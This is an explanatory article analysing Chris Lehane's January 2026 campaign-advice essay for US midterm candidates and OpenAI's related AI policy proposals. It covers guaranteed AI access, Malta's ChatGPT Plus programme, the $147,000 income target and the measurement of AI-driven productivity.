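# OpenAI's January 2026 AI policy agenda for US midterm candidates

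## The essay, its author and the election it was written for

*How to Win as an AI Populist* is an essay of campaign advice by Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Lehane published it on 19 January 2026 in The Prompt, a newsletter from OpenAI's policy staff, and addressed it to candidates in that November's US midterm elections. It contains a diagnosis of the American debate over AI, a speech for candidates to adapt, and six policy proposals that Lehane calls the Fair Chance Agenda. They include a guaranteed minimum of AI access for every American and a new type of company that the public would own about a third of.

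It is not obvious whether the proposals are Lehane's own or OpenAI's. The newsletter introduces the piece as "a personal essay", and Lehane writes that he has shared the advice "in my personal capacity" with candidates who asked. But the newsletter, The Prompt, is a company publication. OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), an earlier issue, describes a weekly US edition and a monthly EU edition. Lehane also cites OpenAI's own foundation in reply to anyone who finds his ownership idea unrealistic. He published the essay during the World Economic Forum, where he was meeting foreign leaders on OpenAI's behalf, according to Lapowsky's profile for the AI news site Transformer, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

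In June, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that employees who advise candidates "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", though it acknowledged that this "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes". It did not mention Lehane's essay. Staff can distance their opinions from the company more plainly by adding a disclaimer, which Lehane's essay lacks. Ball (2026) opens *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture text on OpenAI's website, with a note that its contents are "not necessarily the views of OpenAI".

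The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published under its own name on 3 June is firmer evidence of the company's position. It includes some of Lehane's ideas, among them AI literacy, age checks and construction jobs at data centers. It omits his $147,000 income target and his entire item on health care, and the closest it comes to his one-third public stake is a passing mention of public wealth funds. OpenAI calls its list "not exhaustive", but the cautious reading is that the essay shows what Lehane wanted candidates to say, and that a proposal in it counts as OpenAI policy only where a company document repeats it.

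### Lehane and the 2026 midterms

Lehane, a Democrat, was a lawyer and spokesperson in Bill Clinton's White House, where, according to Lapowsky, he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy". He later helped the home-rental company Airbnb fight local housing rules, then set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates). Fairshake helped defeat candidates hostile to crypto in the 2024 campaign. Lehane advised Sam Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive in November 2023. He joined the company in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August.

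The 18 people Lapowsky interviewed disagree about what Lehane's career has meant for OpenAI. One former employee described a policy team "just like a bulldog", attacking bills that some of the company's researchers supported. The main example was a California safety bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI says it opposed before Lehane had the policy job. A friend and former colleague said that Lehane first has to decide whether a fight matters to him personally. Transformer is not wholly detached from the subject, because its publisher has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded Encode, a nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed. Lapowsky discloses both funding ties.

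The midterms of 3 November 2026 decided all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Lehane writes that candidates were calling because of "the 2025 outcomes", their own polling, and what they were hearing from voters and the press. He presumably means the outcomes of the November 2025 elections. Several Democrats had campaigned that autumn on making companies pay more for the energy their data centers use, and according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* they found more anti-AI feeling below the surface. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* went further, calling anger at the industry "a winning issue". Its example was Altman, who had just said on a podcast that he expected the federal government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". One round of off-year elections is weak evidence for this. The Democrats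 who attacked data centers were mostly running on the cost of living, and it is hard to tell how many of their votes came from concern about AI rather than electricity bills.

Republicans had a different problem because, as the party in power, they were tied to AI's reputation. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* describes how the Trump administration had made AI central to its plans for economic revival and had signed executive orders to curb state regulation. Not all Republican senators were comfortable with that, and all but one joined every Democrat in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws.

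In a second personal essay, *2028* (2026), Lehane wrote that 65% of voters in autumn polling he had seen said AI would be important to their choices. That polling came after most of a year of campaigning on the subject, so it is weak evidence of how much AI mattered to voters in January.

### The argument

Lehane starts from three "realities" that a candidate's AI agenda has to deal with. The US must keep winning the AI race with China. It must keep getting the benefits of AI, and he cites better health outcomes, faster science and gains for small businesses. And Americans must come out ahead on jobs, their children's futures and safety, and the cost of living. The order matters because once a candidate accepts that no politician can risk "having lost AI to the PRC", any proposal to slow development is ruled out before anyone has discussed its merits, and the only question left is who gets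 the gains.

He then rejects two camps. He says accelerationists trust the market to sort everything out and promise a world of cheap goods and optional work. "Doomer elites", he says, expect AI to destroy 20% of jobs and yet "somehow help shrink the national debt", and want a small group of establishment decision-makers to control it. Voters, he writes, "don't believe the accelerationists and don't want to believe the doomers". Lehane thinks the accelerationists' promise is a fantasy, but he says only that the doomers' message is unwelcome, and his own model speech includes a warning that working people will keep losing ground if nothing changes.

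Lehane names nobody, but both portraits resemble rival chief executives. His line about work becoming optional, "like playing sports or a video game", is very close to a prediction made in November 2025 by Elon Musk, OpenAI's estranged co-founder and now its competitor. The "doomer elites" passage is probably aimed at Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which is an inference, but a fairly safe one. In a May 2025 interview, Amodei imagined a future with cancer cured, the budget balanced and 20% of people out of work. That matches Lehane's 20% and would explain his odd aside about the national debt. Amodei's best-known forecast, which GZERO Media cites, is a poorer match because it says AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

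Lehane's two camps leave out most of the people in the debate. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse". This is close to Lehane's own third option, but Murphy was explaining why senators wanted states to keep their power to regulate. Lehane later reported polling in his November essay that found 66% of voters want AI development to go on and 24% would rather pause it. Most of the first group, 53% of all voters, also want stronger safeguards and oversight, which leaves only about 13% who want development without them. Lehane was right that most voters sit between the extremes, but most of those voters want more safeguards, and the January essay offers few.

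OpenAI has also come close to both of the positions Lehane rejects. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an AI licensing agency and independent audits, which would have given experts and regulators a good deal of control. By March 2025 the company was asking the White House to override state AI laws, and Lehane was telling reporters that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* describes both episodes. Lehane sounded a lot like the accelerationists ten months before he told candidates to keep their distance from them, though that doesn't make the third path a bad idea.

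The speech Lehane drafted for candidates begins with wages. The candidate says that pay lagged and costs rose before AI arrived, and that AI is now speeding everything up while a small group pulls ahead of everyone else. The candidate then rejects two extremes. One is to push ahead and leave the market to repair the damage later, which the candidate says towns that lived through the "China shock" (the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports) will not accept again. The other is to slow or stop AI and reserve it for "elites, experts, and regulators", an approach Lehane likens to Europe's. The candidate instead offers a path that "aligns agency with growth" by continuing to advance the technology and giving ordinary people the access and education to make a living with it. The speech concludes that America can win abroad only if Americans are winning at home.

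Lehane's speech is an unusual kind of populism. It describes a small group pulling ahead and two elites entrenching their power, but never suggests that the AI companies might be among them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), published in March, urged enterprising candidates of either party to run against AI-linked harms. It argued that the companies profiting from AI must pay for the harm they cause, from the economic risk of concentrated investment to the damage to journalism and education. Lehane asks instead for a share of the industry's gains, so a candidate who had read both would have had to choose at least which tone to take.

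After the speech come the six proposals:

1. **AI as a basic right:** every American should have guaranteed access to a baseline level of AI before 2030, and schools should treat AI literacy as they treat reading and math.
2. **A "participation economy":** the country should set a national goal that ties AI use and the growth it brings to a middle-class life, with $147,000 as the target income.
3. **Companies aligned with the public:** developers of the most capable models should help pay for training and transition, and the public might own roughly a third of a new kind of corporation.
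4. **Children's safety:** companies should verify users' ages, and children should have time limits and no companion bots (chatbots that act as friends or partners).
5. **Infrastructure:** the US should invest heavily in energy and data centers, in ways that lower electricity costs and create union jobs.
6. **Health care and science:** laws should change so that every family can use AI to improve its health now.

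The essay covers general AI safety law in only part of one sentence, in the fourth item, where Lehane wants children's safety built into "a single national overall AI safety standard".

### Semafor's summary and Trump's plan

Short accounts of the essay tend to follow *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article published two days after the essay. Jones lists free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker for productivity gains, public-benefit corporate structures and age verification for children. The list is a reasonable summary, but a reader who knows only the list will get several things wrong about the essay.

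Lehane wrote "guaranteed access" without mentioning price or who would pay. A guarantee could mean a free product, but it could as easily mean a subsidy or a service that the government buys. The word "free" appears in his earlier article, *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), in which he wrote that "useful, free AI tools should be widely available". The tracker is also an interpretation. Lehane mentions that the country tracks inflation and unemployment, but he asks for a goal and for pressure on AI companies to share real-time data on productivity gains. He does not say who would collect the data or publish the result. The summary understates his position on corporate structure, because he starts with existing public-benefit companies but wants to end up with a one-third public stake. The list omits energy and health care, which make up a third of the agenda.

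Jones also finds the essay "notably different" from President Trump's AI Action Plan, the strategy that the White House published in July 2025. Jones says both treat China's AI ambitions as a threat, but Lehane puts more emphasis on safety measures, clean energy and other uses that appeal to voters. The plan only partly supports this comparison, since it also recommends AI training for workers and new geothermal and nuclear power, the two energy sources Lehane mentions by name. The larger difference is over distribution, because the plan has no counterpart to guaranteed access, an income target or public ownership. Some overlap was to be expected because OpenAI sent the administration a memo while it was drafting the plan. Axios reported that the memo's requests included infrastructure investment and government adoption of AI.

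### OpenAI's policy papers around the essay

OpenAI and Lehane published other policy documents before and after the essay, and some of the later ones develop, harden or drop his January proposals.

- **26 August 2025:** Lehane proposes a "Right to AI" in Semafor, this time explicitly as OpenAI's belief.
- **6 April 2026:** OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers "early and exploratory" ideas, including a public wealth fund and fast-response safety-net programs, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported.
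- **3 June 2026:** OpenAI publishes its official public policy agenda.
- **3 June 2026:** OpenAI also releases *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal safety framework, with a short announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026).
- **September 2026:** OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*; the headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) gives one view of the change.
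- **2 November 2026:** Politico publishes Lehane's memo on the 2028 presidential race, with five questions for candidates, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported; The Prompt carries it two days later.
- **5 November 2026:** OpenAI publishes "Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure", which appears on its news page, *Global Affairs*.

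## Guaranteed access to basic AI

In the first of the six proposals, which is only a few sentences long, Lehane writes that before 2030 "every American should have guaranteed access to a baseline level of AI". He wants AI literacy to be "as fundamental as reading, writing, and math", and wants lifelong learning and certification to be widely available so that people can adapt as the technology changes. He argues that if AI is the printing press of this era, everyone needs to be able to read. He also wants the US to beat China to nationwide AI education.

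Access to AI and AI literacy would need quite different laws. A company can provide access for free, or a government can buy it. Literacy is mostly a job for schools, and members of Congress have little direct power over what schools teach, because states and local districts decide that and federal law bars the national government from dictating a curriculum. A candidate for Congress could promise money for teacher training, while a candidate for governor could promise an AI literacy course.

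Lehane does not define "baseline", and most of the cost depends on the definition. The baseline could be a fixed level of ability, such as that of a good free chatbot in January 2026. That would get cheaper to provide every year, but by 2029 hardly anyone would want it. If the baseline instead rose with the best models, it would stay useful, but its cost would fall much more slowly. Lehane leaned toward the second option in his August 2025 article, where he wrote of "access to AI that keeps getting better", but the January essay has no equivalent phrase.

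### China's 2030 goal

Lehane's claim that China is "aiming for nationwide AI education by 2030" was roughly right when he made it, and has since become more accurate. In a late 2024 notice, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, the Chinese Ministry of Education told local education departments to "basically universalize" AI education in those schools by 2030. The goal covered schoolchildren, and "basically" allows for some places falling short. According to Xinhua's *China to enhance AI education in primary, secondary schools* (2024), younger primary pupils try the technology out, older ones learn to understand and apply it, and senior high school students build projects with it. The ministry had already picked 184 schools as pilot sites.

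In April 2026, three months after Lehane's essay, the Chinese Ministry of Education and four other agencies widened the goal. Their *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) calls for AI education at "all stages of schooling" by 2030 and general AI education "for all of society". Local curricula are to include AI with set class hours, teacher qualification exams are to cover it, and rural schools are to get help offering courses through a national online platform. The plan also calls for large AI models for "ideological and political education", which American candidates are unlikely to want to copy.

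Neither goal guarantees anyone access to an AI product. China's target is about teaching, so it relates to only half of Lehane's proposal. The US could give every citizen a chatbot account by 2029 and still be behind on teaching.

### From a right to "affordable access"

Lehane had introduced the idea as a "Right to AI" in Semafor the previous August. He compared AI to electricity and clean water, and said the right would cover "compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement, and safety". But he said it "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems", and pointed out that most of OpenAI's users were already on free plans. OpenAI could therefore say it was already helping to provide the right as he first described it.

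Lehane's January proposal on access is firmer because it adds a deadline and the word "guaranteed", but it drops most of the detail, including three points he made in 2025. He wanted people to be able to switch easily between AI products and take their data and preferences with them. He wanted governments to change their purchasing rules so that newer AI companies could compete with established contractors. He also called the right to AI inseparable from a right to AI that people can trust, which companies would have to test and answer for.

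OpenAI returned to the idea in its April 2026 industrial policy paper. The newsletter summary, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, explains the "Right to AI" in one line, as treating access like essential infrastructure "by ensuring affordable, widespread availability and training". In a passage that Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI keeps the 2025 limit, reasoning that some advanced systems may need safety controls, so taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models".

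By June, OpenAI had dropped the words "right" and "guarantee". In its official agenda, the company supports policies that "expand affordable access to useful AI" and wants more AI tools, broadband and devices for schools and libraries. AI literacy is clearly company policy, but judging by that document, guaranteed access for every American is not.

OpenAI has also funded outside work on the idea. In August, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, two of which deal with the right directly. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, will draft "a practical framework" for it as part of a study of who owns productive assets. Brazil's Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada will evaluate it while studying what research institutions need to use AI well. The 14 projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits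 for OpenAI's models. They will report in 2027, at least a year after Lehane suggested that candidates promise the right, which leaves at most three years to deliver it.

### The free version of ChatGPT

The cheapest way to provide basic AI is for companies to give it away, and they already do if "basic" is defined modestly. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 6 August that free users would get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text chats, and a button that makes the model think longer about hard questions. The offer was still in place in November, when *ChatGPT gratis* (Medina, 2026) told Mexican readers that text was unlimited but files, images, voice and in-depth research each had their own caps.

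Paying customers get much more. Plus and Pro subscribers had a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. This gap is compatible with Lehane's proposal, since he never promised equal access. A guaranteed baseline could therefore coexist with a very large difference between what rich and poor people can do with AI.

Advertising helps pay for the free version. Three days before Lehane published his essay, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the US launch of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, at $8 a month, and said ads were coming to Go as well as the free version. OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February with logged-in American adults, and by August it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

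According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. It doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

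This deal is an odd basis for a right because OpenAI can change the terms whenever it likes. It changed them twice in 2026, first by adding ads and then, more generously, by lifting the limit on text. Still, such deals are common online, and many people will think this is a good one.

In May, OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* took the comparison to electricity further, saying people should have intelligence available "as much as they need, where and when they need it". American electric utilities generally have to serve everyone in their territory, and state commissions regulate the prices of the investor-owned companies that supply most customers. Neither Lehane's essay nor OpenAI's June agenda proposes any such duty for AI companies, and without one a guarantee of access does not mean much.

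### What a government subscription would cost

A government could make the guarantee itself by buying subscriptions. The US has about 340 million people, so at the $8 price of ChatGPT Go the bill would be:

340 million × $8 × 12 months ≈ $32.6 billion a year

The total cost would fall if AI got cheaper, and OpenAI describes its job as making AI "cheaper, better, and more abundant over time". If the subscription price fell tenfold in a year, the second year would cost about $3.3 billion, or $9.60 per person.

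A fall that steep is unlikely. The cost of a fixed level of ability may drop quickly, but subscribers expect the latest models, so savings that large are realistic only for the version of the baseline that goes out of date. Companies can also pass on savings without lowering prices. When OpenAI reopened its $200 plan to new subscribers, it kept the price and reduced the usage included, saying its models had become more efficient. Some of the savings presumably paid for unlimited chats on the free plan.

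The first-year figure is rough too. A government buying for the whole country would expect a large discount, but it might also want the ads removed, and OpenAI would want to recover the lost ad revenue.

The bigger problem with buying everybody a subscription is that much of the money would pay for something people can already get for free. ChatGPT's text service was free in late 2026, so the $8 subscription price wasn't what stopped most of the Americans who didn't use it. Some would have lacked a decent internet connection or a device, others didn't know what to do with ChatGPT, and others didn't want it. A subscription solves none of those problems, but the broadband and training in OpenAI's June agenda might solve the first two.

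### Malta's agreement

One country has tried something close to Lehane's proposal. On 16 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the government of Malta, which has a little over half a million people, announced what they called the world's first partnership to offer ChatGPT Plus to all citizens. People get ChatGPT Plus free for one year after taking a course, developed by the University of Malta, on the basics of AI, its limits and responsible use. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a government agency, handles distribution. The first phase began in May, and there are plans to include more Maltese citizens living abroad.

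OpenAI's announcement does not mention that Microsoft is also involved. Thian reports in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* that people who finish the course can choose between ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The offer is open to residents aged 14 and over, who log in with their national digital ID. The online course takes about two hours and is available in Maltese or English.

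This neatly joins the two halves of Lehane's proposal, because nobody gets the product without some of the education. It also makes access conditional, and two hours falls far short of treating AI like reading and math. The one-year term is a more serious weakness. Unless Malta renews the deal, the first users will have to go back to the free version or start paying from May 2027, so for OpenAI and Microsoft the program works rather like a government-endorsed free trial.

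Neither OpenAI nor Thian reports what Malta paid or how many people took the course. The agreement shows that a small country can organize an offer like this quickly. Doing so would be harder in the US, which has no national digital ID and has about 600 times Malta's population.

### Publicly owned computing

A government could also own the computers. California's SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. SB 53, a California law passed the following year, set up a consortium to plan the cluster. OpenAI praised SB 53 in its June agenda as a model for safety law but didn't mention the cluster.

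CalCompute is for people who want to build or study AI but can't afford the computing power. It would not give the general public a chatbot, so it offers a different kind of access from the one Lehane describes. A state could in principle use such a cluster to run a freely downloadable model for all its residents, without ads or a subscription. It would then have to operate the service, keep it secure and replace the model every few months, which would be demanding for a public agency.

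### Whether access helps

In his proposal, Lehane assumes that a "participation gap" exists and that access and education would close it, but he gives no figures for the gap. OpenAI reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, "mirroring the broader global workforce", and presents this as evidence of wide access. This evidence is weak because most workers anywhere earn less than $100,000.

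Suppose four-fifths of workers earn less than that, and 30% of them use ChatGPT, compared with 60% of the higher earners. The lower earners would be half as likely to use it but would still make up two-thirds of users (24% of the workforce, against 12% for the higher earners). Measuring the gap would require data on the share of each income group that uses AI, and preferably on what they use it for.

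Even an accurate measurement of the gap would not show that closing it helps people. Someone can have an account and rarely use it, and a student who lets a chatbot do the homework may learn less than one who has no chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in August that "broad access to the technology is only part of the equation". The Brazilian project it is funding will examine what else researchers need to turn access into scientific progress, including training, engineering support and local infrastructure. Malta could also provide some evidence by publishing how many people kept using their subscriptions after the course, and what they used them for.

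An adult who uses a chatbot to write a business plan or dispute a bill may still gain a good deal from access alone. But people who don't know what to do with the tool need teaching more than an account, and teaching is the harder part of the proposal to provide. OpenAI said in May that online instruction from its free training program, OpenAI Academy, had "engaged about 3.5 million people" since January 2025. Even if all of them were American, that would be about 1% of the US population.

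### Who gains from the guarantee

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI would be the main beneficiary. Salvaggio (2026) makes this argument about the April paper in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, but it applies equally well to January's. OpenAI asks governments to treat access to AI like access to electricity and to subsidize it, so public money would create demand for what OpenAI sells. Salvaggio adds that the April paper moves directly from discussing libraries and underserved communities to requesting help with the energy infrastructure that AI companies need, although those communities often bear the burden of data centers.

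Salvaggio also criticizes OpenAI for now proposing broad access after opposing SB 1047, which would have provided some through CalCompute. This is the weaker point, because SB 1047 was mainly a safety bill and OpenAI's opposition to it is little evidence of what the company thinks of public computing. Salvaggio partly concedes this, allowing that OpenAI may have objected to the details or to a state making the rules.

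The main objection is harder to answer. OpenAI would profit, but that alone isn't a sufficient objection, since supermarkets profit from food stamps and few people consider that a reason to abolish them. Food stamps, however, work in almost any supermarket. The best reply to Salvaggio is therefore to give people the same freedom with AI, through a voucher they could spend on any product that meets a public standard, including free models run by a library or a state. OpenAI would then have to compete for customers, which would hold down the price.

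In August 2025, Lehane called for easy switching, portable data and competitive public purchasing, which are most of what people would need to choose between AI providers. Malta offers a choice, but only between OpenAI and Microsoft, which is one of OpenAI's largest investors. The January essay includes no such choice, so Salvaggio's objection is stronger against the version Lehane gave to candidates than against the one he published five months earlier.

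## Tracking productivity gains and sharing them with workers

Lehane's second proposal, which he calls a "participation economy", is about what people earn from AI once they can use it. Lehane wants the country to set a national goal that links AI use, and the growth it brings, to "a good middle-class life", just as it tracks inflation and unemployment. He also wants it to make an income of $147,000 "a real target", push AI companies to share real-time data on productivity gains (increases in what people produce per hour), and loosen occupational licensing, the mostly state-level rules on who may do which jobs.

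All four requests rest on the principle that people who get a lot done with AI should "share in the value they create", along with their companies and executives. But none of the requests moves money from employers to workers. A target doesn't raise pay, and better data can only show where pay has fallen behind. Looser licensing could raise some people's incomes, partly at the expense of those whose licenses protect them from competition.

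### Where the $147,000 comes from

Lehane gives no source for the figure, but his remark that it should stop being "a Reddit argument" almost certainly refers to a dispute from November 2025, when Michael Green, a portfolio manager, attacked the official US poverty line in an essay that spread far beyond financial blogs. In *The Valley of Death*, the version published by The Free Press, Green (2025) called the line a lie.

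The government devised the poverty line in the 1960s by tripling the cost of a minimal diet, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. It has since raised the line with inflation. Families now spend a much smaller share on food, so Green argued that the multiplier should be much larger. The result depends heavily on the share chosen, and Lehane's number is one of many that this method can produce. The official figure Green used for a family of four, $31,200, implies a food budget of $10,400. If food is 10% of spending, the new line is $104,000. If it is 7%, the line is about $149,000.

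Green settled on a threshold of about $140,000. Fortune (2025) quotes him describing it as the point where a family can afford housing, health care, childcare and transportation without means-tested benefits. He based his costs on suburban New Jersey, and the threshold was higher than the median income of four-person households in 37 states.

Economists objected quickly. Jeremy Horpedahl replied in *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* (2025), published by Economist Writing Every Day. A week later, the same site published *Poverty Lines Are Hard to Define* (2025), which argued that Americans are moving up wherever one sets the line. Green claimed to have worked out his cost figures himself, but Winship's *Apocalypse Not* traced them to the Living Wage Calculator, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Noahpinion's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly*, the economics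 writer Noah Smith compared Green's essay to the recurring articles that portray families on $400,000 as struggling.

Most of this criticism is about the word "poverty", which Lehane avoids. Green also retreated from it, telling an interviewer that people on $140,000 are not "literally poor" and that this is roughly what a family needs to pay its bills without government help and start saving, according to NewsNation's *Is $140K the real poverty line?*. That is close to Lehane's "secure middle-class life", though Lehane doesn't explain why his figure is $7,000 higher.

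The number looked more plausible by March 2026, when the Urban Institute, a nonpartisan think tank, estimated that a family with children needs about $145,000 a year to be economically secure. The estimate came out two months after Lehane's essay, so it can't have been his source. CBS News, in *A typical U.S. family needs annual income of $145,000 to thrive*, reported that about 49% of Americans fall short of the institute's threshold for their kind of household. The institute defines economic security generously. According to Governing, a secure household can pay for technology and social activities as well as food and rent, and can save for emergencies.

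The Urban Institute's other figures vary by household, which is a problem for a single national target. Money (2026) reports $96,000 to $150,000 for families, depending on the number and ages of people at home, and about $64,000 for a single person without children. A single electrician in a cheap town could be comfortable on half of Lehane's target. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, publishes separate budgets for ten family types in each community. Budgets like these would make a better target, although they would be too detailed for a campaign speech.

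Lehane also doesn't specify whose income should reach $147,000. In 2024, the latest year with official figures when he wrote, the median for all households, which include retirees and people living alone, was $83,730. His target is 76% higher. The median for married couples was $128,700, and the target is 14% above that. If incomes grew 2.1% a year after inflation, the median for married couples would reach $147,000 in about six and a half years, and the median for all households would take 27.

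Even that assumes the cost of a middle-class life stays the same. Childcare and housing account for much of Green's budget, and AI may do little to make either cheaper. A government could help more families feel secure by reducing those costs, but a target set only in dollars of income would not measure that progress.

### Official productivity and labor's share

Lehane's national goal requires a measure of how much AI is adding to the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked, including the hours of business owners and unpaid family members (*Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026). This measure doesn't separate changes by cause, so it combines gains from chatbots with gains from better machines or a shift of workers into more productive firms.

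Growth over the year was almost unchanged in the next quarter, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported in November. Quarterly figures are much less steady. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave the agency's first estimate for the quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later, its *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reported a revision to 4.9%. The manufacturing estimate was revised from a gain of 0.3% to a fall of 0.5%. If the agency left earlier quarters unchanged, the new estimate would raise growth over the year to about 2.4%.

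Revisions to productivity figures can have little to do with output. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its productivity figures for much of 2024 and 2025 because it had lowered its count of hours worked, while its estimate of output stayed the same. Lehane therefore has a point about real-time data. A candidate who checked productivity in November 2026 would have seen a rather different figure in December.

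The same releases offer a clue about who is gaining. They include unit labor costs, which are what employers spend on pay and benefits for each unit of output. Combining these with productivity gives the growth in hourly pay:

- November estimate: 1.036 × 0.993 ≈ 1.029, so hourly pay grew at an annual rate of about 2.9%.
- December estimate: 1.049 × 0.980 ≈ 1.028, so hourly pay grew at about 2.8%.

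The revision raised the estimate of output per hour considerably but did not raise the estimate of pay. One quarter of data proves little, but this is the pattern Lehane warns about in his speech.

Labor's share of income rises or falls with the same quantities:

labor's share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

If output per hour rises 8% while pay and prices stay the same, labor's share of income falls from, say, 50% to about 46%. In the US, that share has gradually declined since peaking around 1970. The decline began long before ChatGPT, so AI can't fully explain it and may explain little of it.

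Productivity growth of about 2% is also hard to attribute to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job-search site's research arm, thinks the gap between growing output and nearly flat hours could last. But it lists "early productivity effects from AI adoption" as only one possible cause, alongside other efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers.

### What an AI company can see

Lehane proposes solving this with data from the AI companies, which could supply it almost immediately. But these companies observe how people use AI, and productivity depends on what happens afterward.

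If an office worker uses a chatbot to finish 40 hours of work in 37, output per hour rises by 8.1% (40 ÷ 37 − 1). Who benefits, and by how much, depends on what happens to the three hours saved.

| What happens next | Who gains | Official productivity |
|---|---|---|
| The worker does three more hours' work for the same pay | The employer, or customers if prices fall | Rises |
| The worker does more and gets a matching raise | The worker | Rises |
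| The worker goes home early on the same salary | The worker, in free time | Rises if the official count of hours catches it |
| The worker stays at the desk and reads the news | The worker, slightly | Stays the same |

The AI company's records are identical in all four cases. They contain the conversation and perhaps a guess about the worker's occupation, but nothing about wages, prices or when the worker went home. Lehane wants the data "so we know where to support and pay workers more", but these records are least useful for answering that question.

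OpenAI largely accepts this in a later paper, *The Participation Economy* (2026), whose title is Lehane's phrase. Written for G20 ministers and published on 2 September, *The Participation Economy* reports that 30.4% of messages from individual accounts were about work. It adds that counting users cannot show whether people are completing work with AI. It also reports that by May 2026 more than a quarter of sampled users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request for work that would take a person over eight hours. OpenAI warns that these are its model's estimates of the work people requested, and that they don't measure whether Codex finished the work or saved people any time.

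The paper also reports that more than 2 million businesses use ChatGPT, twice as many as a year earlier. Official productivity growth barely moved over the same period. A usage chart would therefore be a poor substitute for the official figure, though the businesses may still have benefited, since new technologies often take years to raise productivity.

OpenAI has not always been so careful. According to heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an earlier report treated heavier users of ChatGPT's reasoning features as more productive. OpenAI's report on the "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI can do and how people typically use it, links advanced use to "measurable productivity impact". Its evidence is that these workers report saving more time.

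Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has tried to estimate productivity gains from conversations more directly. In November 2025 it had its Claude model estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude seemed to cut the time by around 80%. Anthropic calculated that US productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year if the whole economy made such savings over a decade. The method couldn't include the time people spent checking or fixing Claude's work after the conversation ended. A later version that allowed for failed tasks lowered the estimated gain to about one point.

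The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Its survey covers AI from every supplier and includes firms that don't use any. But yes-or-no answers aren't much help in measuring productivity either.

OpenAI's September paper improves on Lehane's data feed by recommending an updated "national scorecard" that connects AI use to results such as wages, output, new businesses and job mobility. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* calls for "BLS-like capacity" to measure employment and wages worldwide. Both ideas would rely on a lot of information from employers and governments. The September paper does not include the $147,000 target or any other income target.

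### What experiments have found

Trials are better than usage data at showing whether AI makes people more productive, because they compare similar workers with and without it. The three hours in the example above come from a trial in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The trial covered 6,000 office workers, half of whom got an AI tool built into their email, documents and meeting software. Those who used it spent three hours less on email each week, and the average saving among everyone with access was about half that. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, presumably because workers can't shorten meetings on their own.

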